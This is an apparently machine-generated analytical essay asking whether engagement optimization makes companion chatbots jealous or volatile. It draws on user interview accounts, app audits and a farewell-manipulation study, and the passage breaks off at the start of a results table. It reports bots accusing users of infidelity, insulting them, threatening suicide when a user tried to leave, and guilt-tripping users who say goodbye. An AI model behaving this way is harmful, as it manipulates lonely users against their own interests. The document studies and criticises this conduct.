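# Emotional volatility in companion bots: can an auditor tell whether engagement optimization caused it?

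## Companion bots, engagement metrics and the possible sources of a jealous reply

Companion bots are chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. Some run on apps marketed for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that a user has come to treat as a partner. These bots sometimes send jealous messages. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen young adults who had dated a chatbot. One of them, a 21-year-old woman, recalled that when she told her Character.AI companion she had a boyfriend, it replied, "Oh, why do you have another man?"

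Several things could have produced that line. Character.AI may have tuned the bot on some measure of how long people keep chatting, and jealousy may have kept them there longer. Whoever wrote the character may have given him a jealous temper. The model may have picked up the line from romance fiction, the woman's own news may have prompted it, or the software may have failed. The line would look the same in every case. So far nobody has published direct evidence that optimizing for retention (the share of users still using a product a set number of days after they started) made a deployed bot jealous.

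The rest of her story does not establish what caused the jealous reply. After she began calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend", the replies grew a little friendlier. When she travelled to his city, the app sent notifications to her phone, including one that read "I could be better." We have the wording only from her memory, because she gave an interview but did not take part in the later stage of the study, in which participants shared screenshots. Chen and Hiniker worked from what users told and showed them, without access to the character's instructions or Character.AI's training records.

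### What companion bots are and how they earn money

California and New York both define companion chatbots in law. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes California's statute as covering systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's statute covers systems that keep information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. Both statutes exclude customer service bots.

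Companies earn money from these products in several ways, often at once. Character.AI offers basic access for free and charges $9.99 a month for a subscription, but Rijo reports that fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, so other income matters. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, walked through five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and found that all of them had an in-app currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the researchers opened a chat. Some apps cap free daily messages and sell more. Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app from ByteDance, combines a 25-yuan monthly subscription with paid story chapters and a virtual currency called "cat food", sold at one yuan per hundred units. Maoxiang has taken in more than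 $22 million through Apple's app store alone, according to Huxiu's *字节跳动猫箱iOS内购收入超2200万美元* (2026).

An engagement metric is any measure of use, such as messages sent, session length or how many users return each day. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) describe a direct link between engagement and revenue in companion apps and infer a motive for tactics that prolong a session.

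High engagement doesn't guarantee that a company makes money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company claimed "a large and engaged user base" and blamed high costs for its failure to generate enough cash. Huxiu reports that it still had about 12 million users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company has to pay for the computing behind every free message, so it might care less about long chats than about whether people come back the next day or pay. An auditor who knows the business model therefore knows of a motive, but still has to find out which metric the company optimized, if any.

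### How companies build a companion bot

A companion bot starts as a large language model. The developer pretrains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. That text includes fiction and forum arguments, so the model learns, among other things, how jealous partners talk. A companion company can instead use a model that someone else has pretrained. After its founders left, Character.AI moved from its own models to open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to the business-research firm Sacra.

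The company then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually conversations in the style it wants. It may also train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for a reply. The company chooses what the score represents, such as the preference of paid raters, a thumbs-up from users, or whether the user sent another message. It can then train the bot further to produce replies that score highly. It can also leave the bot unchanged and use the reward model to choose among several draft replies.

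The product is built around the model. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which users normally cannot see, and often describes the persona, the character the bot is to play. A memory store feeds details from earlier conversations into new ones. Rijo also lists human-like cues that court documents attribute to Character.AI, including typing indicators, "um" and "uh" in speech, and programmed pauses.

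Once the bot is running, the company can compare versions of it in an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to version A or version B and compares a metric such as the share of each group still active after thirty days. It then keeps the version that scores higher and tests it against another. After a year of this, the bot may have gone through dozens of comparisons, possibly without anyone having decided on its overall manner.

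### What counts as emotional volatility

Emotional volatility means that a bot's messages swing between warmth and jealousy, accusation, pleading or hostility when the user's messages do not call for it. Two other patterns are easy to confuse with volatility.

One pattern is steady neediness. A teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes a character that reacts "as though it is upset" when the user says they will be away for a while. A Maoxiang user told Chen and Hiniker that after her morning greeting, her companion would repeatedly ask whether she really loved him. This may wear a person down, but a bot that pleads in the same tone every day is not emotionally volatile.

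The other is one-way escalation, where the relationship only gets more intense. For one of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who used Claude and Gemini, a romance began when she found the words "Thanks to my human partner" at the end of an essay the bot had written for her. A ChatGPT user said his companion started flirting before he had set up any romance. Volatility differs from escalation because it needs a reversal, from warm to accusing and perhaps back again.

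Psychologists who study mood can detect reversals with the mean squared successive difference. *Statistical Conceptualisation of Mood Instability* (Cairns, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 229 studies and found that this was the most common statistic, at 36% of all uses, followed by the standard deviation at 25%. The paper explains the difference using two students' fortnight-long holidays. One student gets a week of sun and then a week of rain, while the other gets sun and rain by turns throughout. The weather is equally variable on both holidays, but far less stable on the second. The standard deviation cannot distinguish them because it ignores order. Researchers' use of the word "volatility" does not show which statistic they mean. For example, *Predicting Emotional Volatility Using 41,000 Participants in the United Kingdom* (2022) uses it for a weekly standard deviation of happiness.

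To apply the successive-difference measure to a bot, a rater (a person or a program) gives each bot message a warmth score v, for example from −3 for hostile to 3 for affectionate. Over T bot turns the measure is

MSSD = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ)²

with the sum running over every pair of neighboring turns. In words: take the change in warmth from each message to the next, square it, and average the squares. Squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling out, and it gives large jumps more weight.

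A bot with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 never changes, so the result is 0, as it is for a bot that stays equally needy throughout. For 2, −2, 2, −2, the changes are −4, 4 and −4, each of which squares to 16, so the average is 16. If the same four scores come in the order 2, 2, −2, −2, the standard deviation is the same, but the measure drops to about 5.3 because the score changes only once. A steady escalation of 0, 1, 2, 3 gives 1. The calculation isn't specific to mood diaries, and *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies successive-difference measures to writing by people and by language models.

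An average can hide a single important message. If a hundred bot turns all score 2 except for one accusation at −2 in the middle, the two jumps give a result of 32/99, or about 0.3, well below the score of the mild escalation. An auditor therefore also counts individual accusations, pleas not to leave and threats. Counting also catches jealousy in affectionate wording, such as "I could be better", which a rater who saw it without context might give a high warmth score.

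Cairns and colleagues add two cautions that matter for bots. The measure assumes equal spacing between observations, but a bot may send messages seconds apart in a chat and then a notification a day later. It also assumes roughly normal data, which is a poor fit for anyone who tends to be in one of two moods. The formula also leaves out the user's messages. A user who writes a breakup scene has asked for an emotional swing, so scores from two bots are comparable only if both received the same or very similar user messages.

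### Optimization artifacts and the other four sources

An optimization artifact is a behavior that nobody asked for and that occurs more often than it would have without selection on a metric, with everything else unchanged. Selection covers any step that keeps or strengthens some outputs, models, prompts or characters because they scored better. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by a similar comparison: whether people are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. But evidence of harm doesn't establish that optimization caused the behavior, because a jealous bot can isolate its user whatever made it jealous.

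Suppose a bot accuses its user in 3 replies out of 1,000, and an otherwise identical bot without the selection step does so in 1 out of 1,000. Selection then accounts for about two-thirds of the accusations, but an auditor usually cannot tell which ones. The auditor therefore has to compare rates of accusation instead of asking why one user got a particular reply. That requires a baseline, which is the same or a similar model without the suspected step.

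Knox and colleagues list engagement objectives among the possible causes of jealous, needy companions, though they say that their causal links are hypotheses. Their main example, the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, fits the theory poorly. Its developers optimized it for engagement but designed it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate", so high engagement evidently does not require quarrels. Chen and Hiniker go further and conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto users". Their interviews are better evidence that companions behave this way than that developers intended it. Some of the escalation and neediness they report came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are general assistants, so the business model of companion apps cannot be the whole explanation.

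The most obvious alternative to engagement optimization is that someone wrote the jealousy into the system prompt or the persona, and that person need not work for the company. Knox and colleagues found a Character.AI character named "possessive boyfriend". Linky offers a category of "Yandere" characters, an anime term for lovers who turn obsessive and violent. Users may pick such a character on purpose or without knowing what they have picked. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants dated a user-made character from a book she did not know, and he seemed like a gentleman at first.

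A model can inherit jealousy from its training data without being instructed to act jealous. Knox and colleagues point to expressions of jealousy in online forums and to dramatic fiction, both of which are plentiful in that data. Asking a model to play a boyfriend may be enough to elicit some of that jealousy. A company that replaces one underlying model with another, as Character.AI did, could therefore change a character's temper without changing any of the company's goals.

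The user can also prompt a jealous reply. A language model continues the conversation it is given, and in many stories a character reacts jealously to news of a rival. Users can steer a bot this way without meaning to, and an angry user may get an angry reply. The change that followed "my boy best friend" fits this account, but it fits a jealous persona equally well, and a bot that selection had made prone to jealousy would probably have softened too.

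The last possible source is malfunction. A model can take in only a limited amount of past conversation. If the part where the user explained about her boyfriend drops out, the bot may respond as if it had just learned of him, which looks to the user like a grudge. Rauh and colleagues logged 65 performance problems in their five apps, including a character that slipped between first and third person and wrote the user's lines as well as its own. They attributed 33 to programming bugs and 25 to weak models, but could not determine the cause of the remaining seven, even with the app in front of them.

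### Where selection can act

Engagement optimization brings to mind a company training a model to be addictive. Training is only one of the places where a metric can do its work:

- Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the company trains against a reward model that predicts continued chatting, the bot itself changes.
- Candidate replies. The system drafts N replies and sends the one with the highest predicted score, a method that engineers call best-of-N. The weights stay as they were.
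- Model versions. The company runs two finished models against each other and ships the one with better retention.
- Prompts. The same contest can decide the wording of a system prompt, a persona or a notification.
- Rankings of user-made characters. The app shows some characters higher up than others, and use or ratings may decide which.

The last of these is easy to overlook because it requires no change to the model. Character.AI users had made more than 18 million characters by the spring of 2026, according to Rijo. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot display usage and rating figures for user-made characters, and that creators earn in-app currency for popular ones. The apps have not made public how they order their lists of characters. If jealous characters hold people's attention longer, and if the apps rank characters by use, then jealous characters will move up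 the lists and creators will have a reason to write more of them. An auditor who compared the model's weights before and after this shift would find no difference.

The five sources can also work together. Selection can only favor behavior that the model already produces occasionally, and pretraining can supply that behavior. For example, a model might produce a jealous line once in a thousand replies because novels contain such lines, and a reward model that scores them highly might raise the rate to three in a thousand. Inheritance and selection are then both causes, and an auditor should not be made to choose between them.

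Cases that combine instruction and selection are harder to classify. A company might write a jealous prompt, test it against a calm one, and keep it because more users came back. Somebody asked for the jealousy, so it is not an optimization artifact under the definition above. Yet users still encounter it only because of the metric, since the company would have dropped the prompt if the calm one had won. Another company might test several wordings of a request for "a passionate partner with feelings of his own", without intending jealousy, and find that the winning wording produces quarrels. That behavior is an artifact, even though the model's weights never changed and the prompt doesn't ask for jealousy. The two companies' bots could send identical messages, so an auditor could tell the cases apart only from the prompt drafts and test records.

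## What users report: jealousy, arguments and the paywall

Companies rarely publish their prompt drafts or test records, so researchers have mostly studied how companion bots behave by asking users. The most detailed accounts of quarrels come from a September 2026 study by Chen and Hiniker. Its sixteen participants were 18 to 26 years old, came from seven countries and had dated bots on fourteen services: Replika, Nomi, Kindroid, Xoul, Character.AI, CrushOn AI, Leakshaven, BIMOBIMO, Maoxiang, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

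Each participant gave an interview of about an hour. Chen and Hiniker then gave thirteen of them a week to complete a diary study, in which they went back through their chats and pasted screenshots onto a digital board with thirteen prompts, such as a bedtime conversation or a task done together. One participant shared an entire chat history. Much of the behavior participants described was warm. The bots agreed with them, comforted them and kept asking follow-up questions, but four of the women also described harsher behavior.

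### Four accounts of a difficult companion

A 23-year-old woman had a bot boyfriend on the companion app BIMOBIMO. It was usually soothing. When she told it that she gave up easily, it replied that backing away "isn't weakness". But when they argued, it would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, "and then you have to pay for more".

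This is the only one of the four accounts in which a quarrel leads directly to a charge, but the quarrel could still have several sources. A language model can write "I'm blocking you" simply because people in its training text write that. If the app had a real blocking function, the company must have built it. Chen and Hiniker don't report which it was. The user evidently could still send messages, since she used them up winning the bot back, so the block may have existed only in the text of the chat. The message limit is weak evidence too, because any long conversation would reach it. It would be stronger evidence if BIMOBIMO's users paid more often after an argument than after a friendly chat of the same length, but only the company has the records to check.

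A 20-year-old Maoxiang user was role-playing a lecture, with herself as the student and her companion as the professor. While she tried to follow the lecture, the bot fixated on a male student in the next seat, accused her of being unfaithful and made her explain herself over and over. A model could easily learn to play a jealous professor from romance fiction, and her scenario may have been enough of a cue. We don't know whether she or the bot introduced the male student. Her own steering explains a good deal of the bot's behavior if she did, but less if the bot did. The same companion also kept asking whether she really loved it, so its persona may have included insecurity. And once a conversation contains several accusations, the model could continue the pattern and prolong the quarrel, even if no metric had ever favored quarreling.

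She also asked the bot to stop turning every topic to sex. They argued about it, but nothing changed. Another participant told her bot to stop doing something similar, and it apologized and then started again. The bot may just have failed to keep following an instruction, though in a person this would look like remorse followed by a relapse. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describe similar failures unrelated to retaining users. One had specified a persona's gender and pronouns, and the chatbot kept contradicting them.

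The Character.AI user whose companion objected to her boyfriend received another notification besides the one about being "better". It read, "Oh, why are you with a person and not me right now?" Unlike a reply, a notification requires the company to build a system that decides when to send it. Apps generally send notifications to bring people back, so engagement is a plausible reason for the timing. The wording could have a different source. If the system just prompts the model for a message in character, and the recent chat mentions a boyfriend and a trip to see him, a jealous line is likely even if the company has never rewarded jealousy.

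The most alarming account also comes from Character.AI. One participant talked to a user-made character from a book she didn't know, and it turned out to be based on a character with a mental illness. It was gentlemanly at first, but later told her "You look like an idiot" and ordered her to change her dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. The persona is the best explanation for this behavior, perhaps along with whatever the model had learned about the book. Another user wrote the persona, although the app's ranking of characters could have helped her find it. She ended the relationship despite the threat and told Chen and Hiniker that she was scared to try another, so the threat failed to keep her as a customer. This is only one case, and some other users may well stay after such a threat.

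### What sixteen accounts can support

Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and wrote directly to people who had posted about their relationships. People with a dramatic story are probably more likely to post one. The interviewers also asked about disagreements and conflicts with the companion, which is reasonable but will bring up quarrels participants might not have mentioned unprompted.

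The screenshots are limited in a different way, since participants chose them. Without the earlier messages, a reader can't tell whether an accusation was uncalled for. Chen and Hiniker acknowledge that full chat histories would have revealed more.

All four accounts come from apps built around companions or characters. None comes from the six participants who dated a general assistant, if Grok counts as one. Engagement optimization would produce that pattern, but so would written personas, since people go to these apps to choose a character. The pattern could also be chance. If four such cases were distributed at random among the sixteen participants, all four would be among the ten users of companion apps about 12% of the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence for a pattern, because the paper quotes examples and doesn't count how many participants had jealous or quarrelsome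 bots.

The larger difficulty is inferring a company's purpose from its bot's behavior. Chen and Hiniker write that the designs "sought to break down the boundaries that the user set", but interviews with users can't establish what a company sought. Some of their own material suggests otherwise. When a Replika user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion replied, "Maybe it would be good for you to go." It added that she would always have it, so the message isn't a clear counterexample, but a system tuned only to keep her in the app would be unlikely to encourage her to go out.

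### Why "dark pattern" does not name a cause

Chen and Hiniker classify these behaviors as dark patterns, which are designs that steer users to the provider's benefit and against their own interest. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of the term. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) collected nineteen definitions from academic papers, laws and official reports. Eight of them require the designer to have intended the effect.

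Mathur and colleagues set out several ways to judge a design, and the most relevant here is its effect on the individual user's welfare. By this standard, a dark pattern is any interface that changes the user's options, or how they are presented, in a way that benefits the designer at the user's expense. The user can lose money, privacy, or time and attention. The definition does not require intent, and Rauh and colleagues made this explicit by adding "regardless of designer intent" when they adopted it for their study of companion apps.

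Chen and Hiniker propose a new category, "relationship-based deceptive patterns", for interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. Some examples predate generative AI, such as confirmshaming, in which a pop-up uses emotional language to make declining an offer feel like letting someone down. The "so that" in their definition could refer to what the designer wanted or only to what happens to the user.

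In the BIMOBIMO case, the user used up her free messages making up with the bot and then faced a charge for more. She lost time and potentially money, while the company stood to gain. Under the welfare definition, that is enough to object to the design, whether a product manager planned the blocking, an A/B test kept it or the model learned it from stories. That may be enough for a regulator, depending on what the law requires, but an auditor who wants to know the cause still has to determine where the blocking came from.

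Whether a design changes what users do is a separate question from what caused the design. Research on dark patterns mostly addresses the first. For example, Mathur and colleagues discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz to call an interface a dark pattern if users accept an offer more than twice as often as they do with an alternative interface. That test can show that a design changes what users do, but not whether selection on a metric produced it.

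Whether jealousy increases sales and whether optimization caused it are separate questions. A fan of a brooding fictional hero could write a jealous character that doubles an app's sales without any optimization. Training on a flawed metric could also make a bot more jealous while driving customers away. Mathur and colleagues saw a need for work on the second question and suggested simulating how machine learning "might naturally converge" on interfaces that harm users.

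### Why conflict might pay

Optimization can favor quarrels only if they are associated with a higher score on some metric. The simplest reason they might be is that making up takes messages. Chen and Hiniker point to people's instinct to repair a relationship after a disagreement, and companion apps can charge for the messages this takes. Suppose an app allows fifty free messages a day and a user normally sends forty. A quarrel that adds twenty takes her over the limit. On an app with an unlimited subscription, those twenty messages bring in no extra revenue and add to computing costs. So this mechanism should be strongest where a company sells messages or judges its bots by the number sent.

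*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports the closest experiment with bots, which tested whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment explains why people keep chatting after a manipulative goodbye. The paper argues that anger could make users write more for a while, to complain or correct the bot, but that the effect would probably not last. If that is right, a quarrel could raise the day's message count without improving retention, and a company would select for quarrels only if it judged the bot by message count. But the experiment tested only goodbyes, not a full cycle of quarrel and reconciliation.

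Another possible reason is intermittent reinforcement, in which rewards arrive unpredictably, as they do from a slot machine. A companion that is sometimes loving and sometimes cold might keep a user trying for the next loving reply. Mathur and colleagues cite research that finds similar variable rewards in online services, but the evidence on intermittent affection comes mainly from abusive relationships between people.

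According to a widely cited theory, victims become attached to abusers because of three conditions: an imbalance of power, captivity, and alternating good and bad treatment. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025), in *The Invisible Abuser*, tried to separate the last from the other two. They interviewed eighteen British women who had stayed with abusive partners out of love, were financially independent and had not been held captive or threatened when the relationship ended. The women described partners who alternated between charm and cruelty. One said she could recall no moment that stood out as really happy from twelve years of a non-abusive marriage, but could name a hundred from the abusive relationship.

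The interviews suggest that such an attachment can form without captivity, but they can't establish that the alternation caused it. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe included only women who had remained attached, so they had no comparison group, such as women who were treated the same way and left at once. All eighteen also reported adversity in childhood, which may have contributed. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that abusers create the attachment deliberately, although they interviewed only the victims. Chen and Hiniker make the same jump from effect to intention about companies.

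Research on ordinary couples suggests that uncertainty has drawbacks. In *Fostering Attachment Security*, situations that gave partners certainty and matching interests increased satisfaction and trust, and insecurely attached people were the most likely to benefit. *Prediction-error in the context of real social relationships modulates reward system activity* cites earlier work in which trust and secure attachment depend more on how predictably a partner responds than on how positively. It also notes that researchers have not yet linked the brain's reward response to changes in attachment to a particular person, a link that the slot-machine account of love seems to need.

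The company may still benefit despite these findings, because engagement metrics don't measure trust. Someone who anxiously checks for a kind reply ten times a day may trust the companion less and still count as a highly engaged user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that people who used models adjusted to seek a relationship became more attached and more distressed at separation, even as the models' appeal to them declined. But seeking a relationship is not the same as swinging between affection and hostility. A test of intermittent reinforcement would need to compare an intermittently warm bot with a steady one of the same average warmth, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

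Jealous messages might also increase time in the app by discouraging users from spending time with other people. Knox and colleagues draw on the psychology of attachment anxiety, a pattern in which a person fears abandonment, needs constant reassurance and may turn hostile when a partner seems unavailable. They hypothesize that users might see other people less to avoid setting off such a reaction from a bot. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomized trial in which companion use drew time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. This suggests that bots compete with people for users' time, but it doesn't show that jealous messages increase the time users spend with a bot. The woman who renamed her boyfriend "my boy best friend" when talking to her bot still went to see him.

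A metric can favor a kind of message that has no effect on how long people stay. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used a regression to predict how many messages would follow each message in a conversation, controlling for how far along the conversation was. After a message that expressed romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were going to chat for a long time anyway may be more likely to bring it up. In either case, a reward model trained to predict further chatting would learn the correlation and could give romantic replies higher scores. The same could happen with jealousy if it is more common in long, intense conversations, but the published result is about romance and doesn't show whether quarrels follow the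 same pattern.

### App tests, store reviews and older complaints

In a study published in May 2026, Rauh and colleagues tested five apps themselves instead of relying on users' memories. One researcher followed a script on a freshly reset phone, first as a new user, then exploring the free features, and finally as a paying subscriber. The researcher also stayed away from each app for 4 and then 25 hours and recorded any notifications. Colleagues annotated the recordings and found 276 dark patterns across the five apps. Many were familiar commercial tactics, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X".

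Rauh and colleagues' study gives better evidence about how the apps make money than about their bots' emotional volatility. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign levels to the user's relationship with a character, and some actions that raise the level unlock more "intimacy". When the researcher announced a plan to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!" Rauh and colleagues stress that this was a single message and that their short sessions could not reveal behavior that emerges over months. A new user who sends a few scripted messages is also unlikely to have mentioned a boyfriend. None of the four accounts from Chen and Hiniker's study involves an app that Rauh and colleagues tested, so the walk-throughs neither confirm nor undermine those accounts.

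The annotators could not agree on how to interpret one case, in which a character made an encounter more sensual although the user had written about something else. This could be a tactic to increase engagement or acceptable behavior for a character that the user had set to "flirty". The annotators had the recording and knew the settings, but they could not determine from these why the model had escalated.

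Rauh and colleagues also collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps from April 2025 to April 2026. For each behavior they wrote a model review, had software find the twenty most similar real reviews for each app, and counted how many described the behavior. When they searched for performance problems, an average of 13.6 of the twenty reviews described them. For manipulative presentation of choices, the average was 6.2. Because each search stopped at twenty reviews per app, these figures can't show how common a complaint is among the thousands collected. They didn't search for jealousy or quarrels, so the lack of a figure for either isn't evidence that such complaints were rare. The reviews are more useful as evidence of malfunction. Users of several apps complained that characters forgot what they had told them, and one HiWaifu user wrote, "It forgets my whole persona's details."

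Complaints about possessive companions predate the newest models. Knox and colleagues quote a 2024 Reddit thread titled "Does your Replika get possessive of you?", in which one user reported that the bot had said several times that "he prefers I don't date anyone else but him". A thread with that title will mostly attract people who have seen possessiveness. Knox and colleagues also cite research by Laestadius and colleagues on Replika users who felt compelled to look after their companion's supposed needs.

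Harm is less prominent in broader samples of Reddit posts. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), 71% of 1,506 posts mentioned no harm, and 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction. Many members of such a community presumably like having a companion, so these figures probably understate the problems of people who quit. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted posts about romance with AI by topic and found that 31% concerned technical issues and another 26% concerned platform rules and changes, including model changes. A companion that turns cold overnight may have been changed by an update, but no one can tell that from a complaint about its mood.

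Where a message appears can sometimes narrow down its source. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a message about "the love that we shared" that users saw when they tried to delete their accounts. One user believed the company had written it to make young people reconsider at the last moment. A model generates the replies in a chat, but an account-deletion notice is normally fixed text that a company's staff have written and approved. The emotional appeal therefore most likely came from instruction, although the company may also have tested several wordings and kept the one that stopped the most people from leaving.

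## The farewell study: an outside audit of six companion apps

When a user says goodbye in the chat, the model writes the reply on the spot, so the reply's source is harder to trace than that of an account-deletion notice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is the most thorough study of these replies. De Freitas and two colleagues audited six apps from the outside, then tested the tactics they found in three experiments with about 3,450 people. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said they chose this moment because a goodbye is "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", which the company can use to delay the user.

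The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three collections of conversations for sixty expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness companion Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Among the longest conversations, the figure sometimes passed 50%. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. But they searched whole conversations, so longer ones also had more chances to contain a match. Most conversations in all three collections had no goodbye, so a tactic that works only at goodbyes can't affect them.

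### How the audit worked

The study was a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run scripted accounts that pose as users. The language model GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to chat casually, as a person would, and to ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a fixed set, such as "It's time for me to head out", and recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times on each app. The "1,200 real farewells" mentioned in the paper's abstract came from these simulated users on real apps.

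Some apps remember earlier chats, so the researchers started each conversation afresh. On Replika, they made a new profile every time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked at random from the popular characters displayed. Chai and Flourish had APIs that let the researchers automate new conversations.

Two authors then read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulation and sorted the replies into them, agreeing almost perfectly. The counts below cover the 1,000 replies from the five apps where they found manipulation.

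| Tactic | What the reply does | Replies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Offers a reward or a secret for staying | 58 |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs permission to leave | 50 |
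| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nobody had said it | 12 |

These add up to 401, although only 374 replies were manipulative, because some replies used more than one tactic.

The researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. With 200 replies per app, chance could shift the higher figures by about seven percentage points either way. It could therefore explain the difference between PolyBuzz and Talkie, but not the gap between them and Chai. Flourish's zero out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

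The overall figure varies between accounts of the study. The five apps average 37.4%, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, which matches neither. The four highest apps average 43.4%, so the 43% may come from a draft that left out Chai, but that is a guess. Abstracts for De Freitas's more recent talks, including the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), give "over one-third", which agrees with the counts.

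Many of these replies are not emotionally volatile. "You're leaving already?", for example, is mildly clingy at most. Emotional neglect and coercive restraint come closer to volatility, because a companion that has been chatting pleasantly suddenly pleads or grabs the user's arm. At least one of the two appeared in 79 to 129 of the 1,000 replies, depending on how often both occurred in the same reply. Jealousy is not one of the six categories.

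### What the audit can say about causes

De Freitas and colleagues do not identify what causes the manipulation. They list model optimization, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes for future research to examine. Elsewhere they are less careful, writing that some platforms "actively exploit" the social conventions around farewells. They also argue that manipulation after only four exchanges must be part of an app's default behavior. That seems right, but a persona or pretraining can produce such a default as easily as optimizing for an engagement metric can.

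The script may also have provoked some of the replies. The simulated user started a conversation, asked several friendly questions and left after four exchanges. A person might well respond with "leaving already?" The researchers didn't give the same script to people, or to a language model without a companion company's tuning, so nobody knows how many of the 128 premature-exit replies would have appeared anyway. They also didn't vary how long the user chatted before leaving, so they couldn't test whether the abrupt departure mattered.

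The choice of characters also makes it hard to tell how much of the behavior comes from the company's model. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the rates describe popular characters, many of which other users may have written to be possessive or domineering. The apps' rankings may also have favored clingy characters. This sample is sensible for estimating what a new user is likely to meet, but the rates reflect both the model and the instructions of whoever wrote each character. Sampling can't explain all the differences between apps, since Character.AI scored below Replika, where the researchers made their own profiles, but it could explain part of the high rates for PolyBuzz and Talkie. An auditor could check by entering the same bland character description on each app that allows it and repeating the goodbyes.

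Chai's low rate is some evidence against the theory that engagement optimization explains the pattern, because Chai has published a method for choosing replies that keep users talking. But the researchers tested Chai through its API, which may not select replies the same way as the app its customers use.

Flourish seems at first to fit the theory better. It is a public benefit company, it sold no premium add-ons at the time of the study, and the researchers predicted that it would not manipulate users. They take the result as support for their assumption that an app's behavior depends on whether its makers design it for wellness or retention.

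Flourish differs from the other apps in much more than its incentives. It offers a single "wellness buddy", while PolyBuzz and Talkie offer role-play with many kinds of characters. In a May 2026 press release, its maker, Flourish Science, describes a safety layer designed by clinicians and therapeutic methods such as cognitive behavioral therapy. Some of this may be newer than the audit, but a wellness app would probably have told its bot not to guilt-trip people anyway. A retention-driven company could give its bot the same instruction and might also score zero. Replika is the nearest comparison because it also gives each user one companion, but many of its users treat that companion as a romantic partner. Flourish's result does show that a companion built on a language model need not guilt-trip its users. To learn more about the effect of incentives, an auditor would need to watch one app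 before and after it changed how it made money, with its characters and instructions held fixed.

De Freitas also has a financial interest in Flourish. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports a trial of the app and discloses that he advises the company and holds shares in it. The farewell paper names Harvard Business School as a funder but doesn't mention this connection. The 2026 disclosure gives no start date, so the connection may have begun after the audit. It is a good reason for someone else to repeat that part of the study, with coders who don't know which app produced which reply, though it is no reason to think the zero is wrong.

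### What the replies did to people

The audit counted tactics but couldn't measure whether they worked. To test that, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion, "Jessie", on OpenAI's GPT-4. In May 2025, 1,161 online participants each chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes and then chose one of three goodbyes to send. The software randomly assigned each person one of six fixed replies. The control reply wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other five represented the tactics from the audit, except ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't say so in advance, so that nobody would stay for the money.

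The table shows the averages after the goodbye. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which other people rated how likely they would be to quit the app on a 100-point scale.

| Jessie's reply | Messages | Seconds | Words | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.23 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 45.6 |
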